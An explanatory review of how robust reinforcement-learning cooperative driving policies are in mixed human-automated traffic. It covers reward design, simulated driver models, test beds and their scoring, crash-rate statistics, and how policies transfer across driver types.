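# Robustness of reinforcement-learning driving policies in traffic with human drivers and in unfamiliar scenarios

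## What is a cooperative driving policy, and what would make it robust?

A driving policy is the rule an automated vehicle uses to choose its next action, such as braking, holding its speed or changing lane, from what it observes. Engineers can write the rule by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. A cooperative policy aims at a better outcome for a group of vehicles, or for traffic as a whole, and not only for the vehicle using it. Researchers mostly study such policies in mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. Learning takes millions of decisions and many crashes, so it happens in simulation, among simulated human drivers. Robustness is the extent to which the learned behaviour still works with drivers, roads and cars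 that differ from those in the simulation.

### One highway merge as a learning problem

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, trained policies on an example small enough to describe in full. A ramp joins a 520-metre road by way of a merge lane 100 metres long, and at most six automated and five human-driven vehicles start out on it. Five times a second, each automated vehicle receives an *observation*: for the five nearest vehicles within 150 metres, whether they are present, where they are relative to its own position, and how fast they are moving relative to it. It then picks one of five *actions*: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or cruise. An ordinary controller turns that choice into steering and throttle, the simulator moves the whole scene forward by 0.2 seconds, and the vehicle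 collects a *reward*:

reward = 200 × collision + speed + 4 × headway + 4 × merging

The collision term is −1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term rises from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. The headway term is the logarithm of the gap ahead divided by the distance the car covers in 1.2 seconds, so a car doing 20 m/s is penalised once the gap falls below 24 metres. The merging term penalises a car still on the ramp, by almost nothing at first and by −1 where the lane ends. The designer chooses the weights, which affect both safety and speed. When Chen and colleagues set the collision weight to 10, the collision rate in medium traffic was 0.1. At 100 and above it was zero, and average speed fell from 24.8 m/s to 23.6 m/s as they raised the weight to 10,000.

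The *policy* is a neural network that takes the observation and outputs a probability for each of the five actions. A training *episode* lasts 100 decisions, or 20 seconds of traffic, unless a crash ends it sooner. Afterwards the algorithm computes the *return* that followed each action, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r terms are successive rewards and γ is a discount factor. With γ set to 0.99, a reward five seconds away is weighted at about 78 percent. Actions that led to a higher return than the network had predicted become more probable, and the others become less probable. Chen and colleagues ran about 20,000 episodes. The basic procedure contains no theory of how people drive, so the policy learns about other drivers only from the results of its actions in training.

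The reward encourages cooperation because each automated vehicle receives the average of its own reward and its neighbours'. Suppose an automated car on the through lane slows from 25 to 20 m/s to let another automated car merge. It loses a quarter of a point per decision, while a car stuck at the end of the merge lane loses four. The through car would have little reason to make room if it received only its own reward, but with averaging, the stuck car's loss also lowers the through car's reward.

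### Several learners, each with a partial view

Six vehicles with five actions each have 15,625 possible joint actions at every step, so most designs let each vehicle choose its own action. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, Yan and Wu (2021) gave every automated vehicle a copy of the same network and limited each copy's input to the area near its vehicle. The same policy can therefore run on three cars or thirty.

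The formal name for this situation is a partially observable stochastic game. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, write it as

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, γ⟩

I is the set of agents, here two or more automated vehicles. S is the set of possible states of the whole scene, Aᵢ is the set of actions open to vehicle i, and Oᵢ is the set of observations it can receive. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the scene passes from state s to state s′ when the vehicles take the joint action a. Rᵢ is vehicle i's reward, and γ is the discount factor, as before. At each step, vehicle i receives an observation oᵢ rather than the state s, draws an action from its policy πᵢ, and receives its reward. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes its expected return.

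In this tuple, human drivers are part of P, which describes how the scene changes from one moment to the next, rather than agents. For the learner, a new kind of driver therefore means a change in P.

Traffic is "partially observable" to an automated vehicle partly because the vehicle's range of observation is limited. The vehicle also has no access to other people's intentions or planned manoeuvres and must infer them from how they move, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. A patient driver and an impatient one at the same position and speed look identical in a single snapshot, so Valiente and colleagues feed their network a short history of snapshots.

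There is a further difficulty when vehicles learn together. To any one of them, the other automated vehicles are also part of the surroundings, and their policies keep changing. Pulling out may pay early in training because the car behind always slows, and fail later because that car has learned to accelerate. Valiente and colleagues soften this by freezing all policies but one, training that one for a while, copying the result to the others and repeating. (Self-play goes further and lets the policy under training drive all the traffic.)

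### What there is to gain

Merging clearly shows the need for cooperation, since a car on the ramp can do little unless someone in the through lane makes room. In the merge that Valiente and colleagues designed, one automated vehicle slows down to hold back the aggressive human drivers behind it while the other automated vehicles accelerate away, which opens a gap for a human driver on the ramp. No automated vehicle can do this alone, and the one that slows has a worse trip. They set the trade-off between a vehicle's own interests and those of others with an angle φ, adding cos φ times the vehicle's own reward to sin φ times everyone else's. The vehicle considers only itself at 0 degrees and only others at 90 degrees, and traffic is best at an angle in between.

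The other running example is the stop-and-go wave. In dense traffic, a small disturbance can grow as each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front, until some cars stop. The jam then travels backwards along the road. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing put its speed at about 15 km/h and the loss of road capacity when traffic breaks down at around 20 percent. A wave can form without an accident or bottleneck. One appeared when Japanese researchers asked 22 drivers to circle a 230-metre track at a steady 30 km/h, according to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* in Plus, an online mathematics magazine.

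In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the trial on a slightly larger ring with one computer-controlled car among 21 or 22. The car held close to the average speed of the traffic instead of surging and braking with the cars ahead. The wave died down, fuel use fell by up to 40 percent, and traffic flow rose by up to 15 percent. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a ring-road trial in which the wave came back once the automated car returned to human driving. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report that a single vehicle in one of the four lanes of I-24 near Nashville also evened out the speeds around it.

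People designed all of these controllers by hand, so the trials show only what a learned policy might achieve. The ring also provided favourable conditions, because it had a single lane and the drivers were told to close any gap that opened in front of them. On a motorway, as Stern and colleagues note, a large gap may draw cars in from the next lane. The benefit depends on how nearby drivers behave, and simulations use a formula to model that behaviour.

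### The drivers in the simulator

The usual formula is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber and colleagues set out in 2000. It gives a car's acceleration, dv/dt, from its own speed and the car ahead:

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²)

g = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed and v₀ is the speed its driver would like. The exponent δ, normally 4, sets how acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. The actual bumper-to-bumper gap is s, and the gap the driver wants is g. The wanted gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by speed, and an allowance that depends on Δv, the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead. The maximum acceleration is a, and the braking the driver finds comfortable is b. On an empty road the last term of the first line vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. When s shrinks below g, that term exceeds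 1 and the car brakes.

Lane changes need a separate rule, and the usual one is MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", which Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, present as an add-on for a wide class of car-following models. A driver changes lane only if both of these hold:

n′ ≥ −B

(x′ − x) + p · ((n′ − n) + (o′ − o)) > Δ

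The letters x, n and o are the current accelerations of the car that may change lanes, the car that would be behind it in the new lane, and the car now behind it in the old lane. The primed letters are the accelerations that the car-following model predicts for the same three cars after the change. B is the hardest braking the driver will impose on the new follower, p is a politeness factor that weights other drivers' gains and losses, and Δ is the smallest advantage for which the driver will change lanes.

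The two formulas produce one type of driver with their usual parameters. Valiente and colleagues searched for settings that would produce three types, all with a desired speed of 30 m/s. The table gives their settings and each driver's desired gap at 20 m/s.

| | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill distance s₀ | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Time gap T | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
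| Maximum acceleration a | 7 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking b | 12 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Politeness p | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Smallest advantage Δ | 0 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| Braking limit B | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| **Desired gap g, car ahead at equal speed** | 1 + 20 × 0.5 = **11 m** | 2 + 20 × 1 = **22 m** | 6 + 20 × 3 = **66 m** |
| Desired gap g, closing at 5 m/s | 16 m | 33 m | 101 m |

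Cars settle into slightly wider gaps than their drivers want, because at a steady speed the gap term has to cancel the driver's tendency to speed up. Dividing the desired gap g by √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ) gives actual gaps of about 12, 25 and 74 metres. A five-metre car merging into the middle of a gap would have 34 metres at either end among conservative drivers, but less than four among aggressive ones, where someone would have to make room.

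The lane-change rule also separates the drivers. Suppose a move gains the driver 0.5 m/s², makes the new follower brake at 1.5 m/s², and does not affect the old follower. That braking is within every driver's limit. The aggressive driver changes lanes because 0.5 is more than 0. The moderate driver subtracts 0.3 × 1.5, which leaves 0.05, too small a gain for it to move. The conservative driver also stays in lane, because its result is negative.

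These driver models are caricatures. Braking at 12 m/s² is beyond the roughly 9 m/s² a real car can manage, so the safety condition hardly constrains the aggressive driver. IDM also has no reaction delay or lapses of attention, and its braking term keeps it from running into the car ahead. Rahmani and colleagues write that such rules reproduce important features of aggregate traffic but struggle with the variety among individual drivers, and that popular simulators still typically rely on simple rules or replayed recordings. In the merge that Chen and colleagues built, every human driver has the simulator's default parameters plus 5 percent random noise, so the policy encountered nearly identical drivers over 20,000 episodes.

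### What "robust" has to mean

A policy is robust to a change in conditions if it performs nearly as well after the change, with no further training. A claim that a policy is robust is therefore of little use unless it names the change. Let J(π, E) be the performance of policy π in conditions E. If E is the training conditions and E′ the changed ones, robustness means J(π, E′) ≥ J(π, E) − ε, where ε is the largest acceptable loss in performance.

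The choice of measure can also hide differences in safety. Valiente and colleagues score transfer with an error that gives two-thirds of its weight to the percentage of episodes with a crash and one-third to the percentage of distance lost. A policy that crashes in 10 percent of episodes and loses no distance scores 6.7, the same as one that never crashes but covers 20 percent less distance.

The changes fall into separate kinds, which affect different parts of the game. Changing the *other drivers* changes P. They may have different IDM parameters, follow a different formula, or be people, who adjust to the automated vehicles around them. A policy trained in traffic that always leaves a 74-metre gap has no need to learn how to open one, and Valiente and colleagues found that transfer was worst from conservative traffic to aggressive.

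*Road and traffic* include the road layout, the traffic density and the penetration rate, which is the share of vehicles that are automated. A policy trained for merging may be used at an exit ramp, or a policy trained on two intersections may be used on a grid of nine. The penetration rate changes the task. Yan and Wu's busiest small network holds about 30 vehicles at a time, so the policy has to coordinate about 30 cars under full automation, but at a rate of 10 percent it controls about three and has to influence the rest through them.

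*The vehicle's own sensing and dynamics* are the easiest to forget, because simulators tend to supply exact positions and a simplified car. In Chen and colleagues' merging scenario, a vehicle moving at 25 m/s travels five metres between decisions. If its observations arrive one decision late, it is a car length from where the policy places it, which is more than the margin it would have between two aggressive drivers. Training with every type of driver in the table would not prepare the policy for this delay.

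A high average score in training conditions does not show that a policy is robust. Suppose one merging policy always changes lanes at the middle of the merge lane, while another does so at the same point only if the gap is longer than 20 metres. Among conservative drivers who always leave gaps that large, the two policies act identically and earn the same returns. Among aggressive drivers who leave only 12 metres, the first policy forces its way in and the second waits. No amount of training data from traffic with the conservative drivers could reveal this difference, because the average score covers only situations that occurred.

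The average return also gives little weight to situations that came up rarely. With a collision penalty of 200, a crash in one episode out of a thousand lowers the average return by 0.2 points before discounting, while a policy can earn up to 100 points from speed alone. Chen and colleagues checked progress during training on three episodes at a time, so they would almost never have seen such a crash.

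In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained highway policies against eight driver models, one model per policy, and then tested every policy against independently fitted versions of all eight. Policies trained among rule-based drivers, such as IDM with MOBIL, generally earned less reward when they met drivers that a neural network had learned from recordings of German motorways. Policies trained among the learned drivers maintained their performance fairly well among rule-based ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that testing only in training conditions could overestimate a policy's practical use. However, the learned drivers crashed at rates of 45 to 63 percent when run on their own in simulation. The drop in reward is therefore good evidence that the policies depended on the drivers they had trained with, but much weaker evidence of how they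 would perform among real drivers.

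## How is robustness tested, and what can each test show?

Jiang and colleagues changed only the simulated drivers and kept the road and the cars the same. This kind of robustness test costs the least but is the furthest from real traffic. Tests with recordings, people or real vehicles are more realistic, but they cost more per trial and give the tester less control.

### Scripted drivers with new settings

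The tester changes the parameters of the driver model and runs the trained policy in new episodes without further training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), for example, varies the driving style of the surrounding vehicles and the density of traffic, and measures safety and efficiency. Thousands of episodes are easy to run, and if crashes rise when only the drivers' time gap has changed, the tester can attribute the rise to that change.

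Changing a driver model's parameters does not change its rule, however, so a policy may cope with every setting and still fail against a driver who follows a different rule. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, therefore changed the rule. The standard driver in their simulator brakes as soon as the tested car enters its lane, while their "assertive" driver does not react until the tested car has fully merged.

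### Replayed recordings

Log replay tests a policy in recorded traffic. The best-known source is nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). The simulator replaces the recorded driver with the tested policy and moves all other road users along their recorded paths. Their manoeuvres are therefore real, but they don't respond to the tested car. If the policy slows down where the recorded driver did not, the car behind runs into it.

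In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running four driving systems through the same scenes twice, once with replayed cars and once with cars that brake when something blocks their way. A collision counted as the tested car's fault unless that car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Across 656 pairs of episodes, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed cars to 9 with reacting cars. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6 percent followed hard braking by the tested car. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

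Log replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If the drivers in a recording slowed to let the original car merge, they slow again for the policy, however badly it merges. A more basic problem for a cooperative policy is that no replayed car will move into a gap it opens. Replay can therefore show that such a policy avoids crashes, but not that it helps other drivers.

An even weaker test compares the path a policy plans with the path the human took. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example with a car recorded at 100 km/h. A policy that safely drives at 70 km/h in the same lane averages 18.75 metres from the recorded positions. One that stays at 100 km/h but swerves 1.8 metres off the road averages 0.90 metres, so it scores better.

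### Traffic that reacts

In nuPlan's reactive mode, other cars start from their recorded positions and then follow the centre of their lane using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths. Making the cars reactive removes most of the false rear-end collisions, but the test again depends on a driver model.

*CaRL* (2025) replayed the original human drive and scored it 93.5 out of 100 when the other cars followed the recording, but 80.3 when they followed IDM. In a similar test in *TerraZero* by Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), the human drive scored 82, and its average on the collision term implies an at-fault crash in roughly one scene in seven. The drivers had not crashed in reality, but their replayed drives could not steer around IDM cars that left their recorded paths. Scoring above the human drive in IDM traffic therefore does not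 show that a policy drives better than a person.

Simulator faults add to the count of failures. Hallgarten and colleagues examined val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, using PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that cannot change lanes. It scored below 60 in 51 scenes. In 20 of them, the simulator caused the low score by starting the car off the road or too close to an obstacle, or by making an object appear suddenly. In eight more, IDM cars behaved unsafely, for instance by running a red light. Another 13 were basic mistakes by the planner, and six were collisions with replayed pedestrians. The last four were collisions at merges, where IDM cars do not react to vehicles in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to join. Anyone testing merging in this simulator would have to fix this behavior first.

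Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, reached a similar result with Waymax, a simulator built on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. Their policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They attributed 55.6 percent to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars and 41.7 percent to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping, leaving five that the policy could have avoided. They classified their own policy's collisions, but released videos of them.

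One remedy is to use several kinds of traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with cars that use a learned driving model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests the same planners against eight kinds of traffic, including IDM, log replay, a model trained on human driving, and drivers with aggressive, normal and cautious styles. In 1,000 busy scenes, PDM-Closed scored 24 among IDM cars and 8 among cautious ones. Cautious traffic can be harder because cars that keep yielding block a planner that cannot go around them.

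### Searching for failures

Ordinary traffic rarely challenges a policy, so testers also construct hard cases. Hallgarten and colleagues built InterPlan by adding roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, or by setting a destination that requires a lane change. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds 80 rare scenes designed to be "recoverable", meaning a good driver could still get through.

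A program can also search for failures. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control the eight cars nearest the tested one and rewarded it only when the tested car crashed. In one case, three cars boxed the tested car in until it crashed. Such a crash is weak evidence of a flaw in the policy if no driver could have escaped, which is why it matters to restrict tests to scenes where a crash can be avoided.

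A search for failures can show that one is possible and what it looks like, but not how often it would occur on the road. A search that finds none is weak evidence of safety. Beard and Baheri (2022) point out in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* that searches based on reinforcement learning tend to keep exploiting failures they have found and to cover the remaining possibilities poorly.

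### People, test tracks and open roads

In a driving simulator, a person drives one of the cars around the tested vehicle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* describes a virtual-reality simulator that moves in six directions. A person can misread the automated car, lose patience with it or learn to exploit its caution, and IDM models none of this behavior. But each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time, so the samples are small, and people may take more risks when a crash cannot hurt them.

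Tests on closed tracks include the effects of real brakes, steering and delays. Miniature cars can reproduce some of these effects more cheaply, though they do not grip or brake like full-size ones. Feng and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running open-source driving software on a highway track and an urban track, while a computer fed it the positions of simulated surrounding cars. The ring trial by Stern and colleagues used real cars with human drivers. Reports of track results should therefore state which parts were real.

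Tests on open roads expose a policy to real traffic and conditions, but nobody can replay a situation with a different policy, and a safety driver often takes over before the outcome is clear. Developers count these takeovers, or "disengagements". Feng and colleagues put the disengagement rate for the best automated vehicles in California's 2021 reports at about 2 per 100,000 miles, and the crash rate of average American drivers at about 0.2 per 100,000 miles. They treat this as a sign that automated vehicles were less safe, but note that critics consider the disengagement figures biased. The comparison is also weak because many disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

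### What the public test beds reward

Most published results come from a few public test beds, and a policy can do well on one by behaving in a way that another penalises.

| Test bed | Scenes | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Synthetic towns, with routes of 1–3 km and staged emergencies | Completing the route, with penalties for collisions, red lights and other violations |
| nuPlan (val14) | 1,118 recorded scenes | Collisions at fault, staying on the road and in the right direction, progress, safety margin, speed limit, comfort |
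| Waymax | 44,097 recorded scenes of 8 seconds | Separate figures for collisions, leaving the road, progress and distance from the recording |
| InterPlan | 80 altered nuPlan scenes | nuPlan's terms plus required lane changes, with zero for getting stuck at an obstacle |
| AlpaSim challenge 2026 | Thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries | Collisions, leaving the road, failing to make progress |

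Readers need more than the name of a test bed to know what was tested. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark built on CARLA, has 220 routes, each only about 150 metres long. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues created their own from distance driven, collisions and departures from the road.

nuPlan's score for one scene is

score = C · R · D · M · (5·margin + 5·progress + 4·speed + 2·comfort) / 16

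Any of the four factors in front of the brackets can reduce the score to zero. C is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 after hitting a single object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. R is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area, and M is 1 if it makes the minimum progress. D falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0 as the car drives farther against oncoming traffic. The terms in brackets range from 0 to 1, and "margin" is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision.

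The score has no term for red lights. Suppose a light changes and a car can stop only by braking hard. Stopping breaks the comfort limit and lowers the score by 2/16, so an otherwise perfect drive scores 0.875. If the car runs the light and nobody is near, the drive scores 1. In CARLA, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note, the penalty for running the light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. A policy tuned to either score would look poorly behaved on the other.

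nuPlan's definition of fault also matters for cooperative driving. The tested car is at fault if it hits a stopped vehicle or one in front, or if it collides with a car in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another car hits it from behind. But a policy that slows down to open gaps creates exactly that risk, and a simulation can run up many such crashes without any loss of score.

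The choice of scenes can also reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues list two versions of a planner related to PDM-Closed, one that considers 15 candidate paths at each step and one that considers 60. The 15-path version scores slightly higher on val14, 92.3 to 91.6, but much lower on InterPlan's unusual scenes, 42.0 to 63.7. PDM-Closed scores 92 on val14 and 42 on InterPlan. InterPlan has only ten scenes of each type, however, so a single scene can change the result for its type by ten points.

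The AlpaSim challenge, run by KE:SAI with NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, addresses some of these weaknesses. The test scenes are private and each team has a fixed number of official attempts, which limits how much teams can tune their policies to the scenes. The policy works from simulated camera images and must fit into 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. It should also produce a new plan every tenth of a second, which rules out policies that drive well only if the simulator pauses while they compute.

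### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a policy completes 100 independent episodes without a crash. If its true crash rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent. The test therefore cannot exclude a crash rate of almost 3 in 100 at 95 percent confidence. In general, zero crashes in n independent episodes put an upper bound of about 3/n on the crash rate at that confidence level. Ten scenes repeated ten times with small variations provide much less evidence than a hundred different scenes, because the repeats are not independent.

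The same reasoning works for distance. American drivers travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to figures that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. If an automated vehicle crashed exactly that often, the probability of covering d kilometres without a crash would be e^(−d/829,000). This probability falls to 5 percent at 3.0 × 829,000, or about 2.5 million km, so the vehicle would have to travel that far without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it crashes less often than American drivers do. A single crash raises the requirement to 3.9 million km. If the developer changes the policy, kilometres driven under the old one no longer count in full.

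These totals depend on which human crash rate is used as the baseline. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also cite a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. Showing that a policy matches that rate takes only about 74,000 crash-free kilometres. The crash rate that counts as "as safe as a human" can therefore differ by a factor of 33, depending on the baseline.

Testing robustness also means comparing two conditions, which takes more data than checking one. If new drivers double a policy's crash rate from 2 to 4 percent, a tester needs about 1,140 episodes in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 percent takes about 11,700 episodes in each condition. Using the same starting scenes in both conditions removes some of the noise, but often not enough. With their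 656 pairs, Li and colleagues could say only that switching to reactive traffic changed the at-fault collision rate by between −2 and +10 percentage points.

### Making crashes more frequent without distorting the rate

Feng and colleagues found a way to shorten such tests. In ordinary simulated traffic, the vehicle they tested crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million episodes, each 400 metres long. Pinning down a rate to within 30 percent, at 90 percent confidence, takes about 30 crashes and therefore 190 million episodes. Their alternative was to make dangerous manoeuvres more common and then correct for having done so:

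crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if episode i ended in a crash and 0 if not. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that episode's manoeuvres in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 10,000 opportunities on the road but once in ten in the test, a crash that follows it in the test counts as a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

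It is hard to know which manoeuvre to make more common, and when. Most moments in traffic are harmless, and a program can't learn about crashes from them. Feng and colleagues discarded those moments, which in one experiment were 99.3 percent of the data, and trained a network on the rest. In their test traffic, 0.32 percent of episodes ended in a crash, so they counted each crash, on average, as about one 20,000th of a real one. The corrected crash rate matched the rate from ordinary simulation after an average of 91,000 episodes, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million. On the two tracks, 156 and 117 runs were enough, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the same learning method to test traffic that adapts.

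The correction works only if every manoeuvre that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. P must also be accurate. Feng and colleagues estimated it from recordings of normal driving, so the resulting crash rate applies to traffic in which people drive as they did in the recordings. If people treat an automated car differently, for instance by cutting in because they expect it to brake, the estimate will be wrong even though it is precise. The way the network is trained can also cause errors. A more standard training method gave crash rates that were too low, which Feng and colleagues could tell because they had also run the slow test.

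### Variation between tests and between training runs

Running the same test twice does not always give the same result. When Li and colleagues repeated their episodes, 5 to 6 percent changed from crash to no crash or the reverse. The test procedure affects how much results vary. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a version of Bench2Drive with a shorter time limit and cleaner rules for ending an episode. This version gave much smaller standard deviations than the official one.

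More episodes reduce that noise but not the variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning starts from a random network and explores at random, so two runs of the same program produce different policies. Distelzweig and colleagues trained each of their learned planners three times. One planner scored 52.4 on average against replayed traffic, with a standard deviation of 5.6 between runs. With only three runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average extends about 14 points either way. Against cautious traffic, the same planner scored 39.1 and a simpler one 40.1, which is no evidence that either is better. A paper that tests a single trained policy, even over a million episodes, can't show how well the training method works in general.

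### What a robustness claim should state

Readers need the level of detail in this invented example: "We trained five policies and ran each for 10,000 episodes with the human drivers' time gap at 1.5 seconds and another 10,000 with it at 0.8 seconds. The share of episodes with a collision, whoever caused it, rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent with the shorter gap. For a hand-written controller in the same traffic, it rose from 0.4 to 1.6 percent."

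A robustness claim should state the size of the change, because "more aggressive drivers" could mean a time gap of 1.4 seconds or 0.4 seconds. It should also include a comparison controller, because the new traffic may be harder for every driving system. On InterPlan, for example, every planner that Hallgarten and colleagues tested scored far below its val14 result, so a learned policy's drop between the two does not by itself show that it is fragile. The rule for assigning fault can matter more than any of the other details. In the replayed scenes that Li and colleagues ran, a report that counted only collisions caused by the tested car would leave out most of the collisions.

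## What happens when the human drivers change?

Valiente and colleagues trained cooperating cars among one type of simulated driver and then tested them among other types without further training. They found that a policy can come to depend on courteous drivers and do badly among drivers who don't give way. The size of the change matters a great deal when comparing such results, because researchers have altered the drivers' settings by anything from 5 percent to a factor of six.

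### Four automated cars among eighteen human drivers

Each simulation puts four automated and 18 human-driven vehicles on a highway with either an on-ramp or an exit. One human driver has to merge or exit and needs the automated cars to make room. Valiente and colleagues assume that radio links give each automated car an accurate view of the vehicles within its range. The policy receives this view as a short series of images, with separate layers for automated cars, human-driven cars, the vehicle trying to merge or exit, and the road. Pixel values encode each vehicle's speed relative to the observing car, but the images don't label drivers as aggressive or patient.

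The angle φ again sets the balance between a car's own interests and those of others in the reward for automated car i:

Rᵢ = cos φ · rᵢ + sin φ · Σⱼ (W·rⱼ / dⱼ^λ + w·mⱼ / dⱼ^μ)

Here rᵢ is the car's own reward for things like speed and avoiding crashes, and rⱼ is the corresponding reward of a nearby vehicle j, automated or human-driven. The term mⱼ is 1 if that vehicle had to merge or exit and has just done so, and 0 otherwise. W and w are weights, and dⱼ is the distance to the vehicle. The exponents λ and μ set how quickly a vehicle's importance falls with distance. If λ is 1, a car 40 metres away counts half as much as one 20 metres away.

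The angle φ represents what psychologists call social value orientation, the weight a person gives to others' interests relative to their own. Valiente and colleagues gave their cars the angle that produced the best overall traffic, and compared them with "egoistic" cars at 0 degrees.

The network estimates the discounted return that would follow each of the five possible actions, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. Training lasted 10,000 episodes. The car chose all of its actions at random at first, and 5 percent of them at random by the end.

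A safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out. It simulates the action a few steps ahead against every nearby vehicle and computes the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres away and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of four seconds. If the time falls below a threshold, the filter blocks the action. In training, the blocked action goes into the data with a penalty, so the network also learns to avoid it. In testing, the car takes the action with the highest estimated return among those that pass. The filter picks the safest action only if every action fails the check, because a car that always took the safest action would hold up traffic.

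Time to collision can be misleading in dense traffic. If one car follows another at 11 metres and both drive at 20 m/s, the gap is not closing, so their time to collision is infinite. If the front car then brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car does not react, they collide 1.9 seconds later. Such a filter therefore works only as well as it predicts what the other drivers will do next.

### Learned reliance on courteous drivers

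The simulated human drivers follow IDM and MOBIL with aggressive, moderate or conservative settings. Valiente and colleagues tried out parameter values in the simulator and classified the resulting driving by two measures, rather than fitting the settings to recordings of people. One measure rises when a car repeatedly approaches slower vehicles, a sign of speeding, and the other detects sudden lane changes. A fourth kind of traffic draws each driver at random from the three types.

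Four kinds of traffic on two road layouts make eight training conditions. Testing the policy trained in each condition in all eight gives 64 combinations. In 24 of these, the drivers differ from those in training but the road layout is the same.

Policies did best in the conditions they had trained in, and worst when they had trained among conservative drivers and then met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues believe that the automated cars learned to rely on conservative drivers to give way to the merging or exiting vehicle. Aggressive drivers do not give way, and the automated cars had not learned to make room themselves.

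The learning method makes this explanation plausible. In conservative traffic, an automated car that slows down to let someone in loses speed and gains little, because the merge would have succeeded anyway. The network's estimated value for slowing down is therefore lower than for keeping speed in most situations it encounters. Among aggressive drivers, the merge may succeed only if an automated car slows down, and the reward for a completed merge can outweigh the lost speed.

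Policies transferred better in one direction than the other, and the same reasoning suggests why. A car trained among aggressive drivers may lose a little distance by making room for someone who did not need it, but this should seldom cause a crash. The highway policies that Jiang and colleagues tested also transferred better from less orderly learned drivers to rule-based ones than the reverse.

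Difficulty may also explain part of the asymmetry, since aggressive traffic could be harder to drive in. It cannot explain all of it, because policies trained among aggressive drivers did better there than policies that were not. The reliance on others is still an inference from the scores. A direct test would count how often the automated cars slow down for a merging vehicle after each type of training.

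It is also unclear which part of the drivers' behaviour the policies relied on. Valiente and colleagues distinguish aggressiveness from selfishness, giving the example of a selfish driver who drives cautiously to protect himself, but in their simulated drivers the two traits vary together. The aggressive type is the least polite and follows most closely, while the conservative type is the most polite and leaves the longest gaps. A policy trained among conservative drivers could therefore depend on their long gaps, their courtesy when changing lanes, or both.

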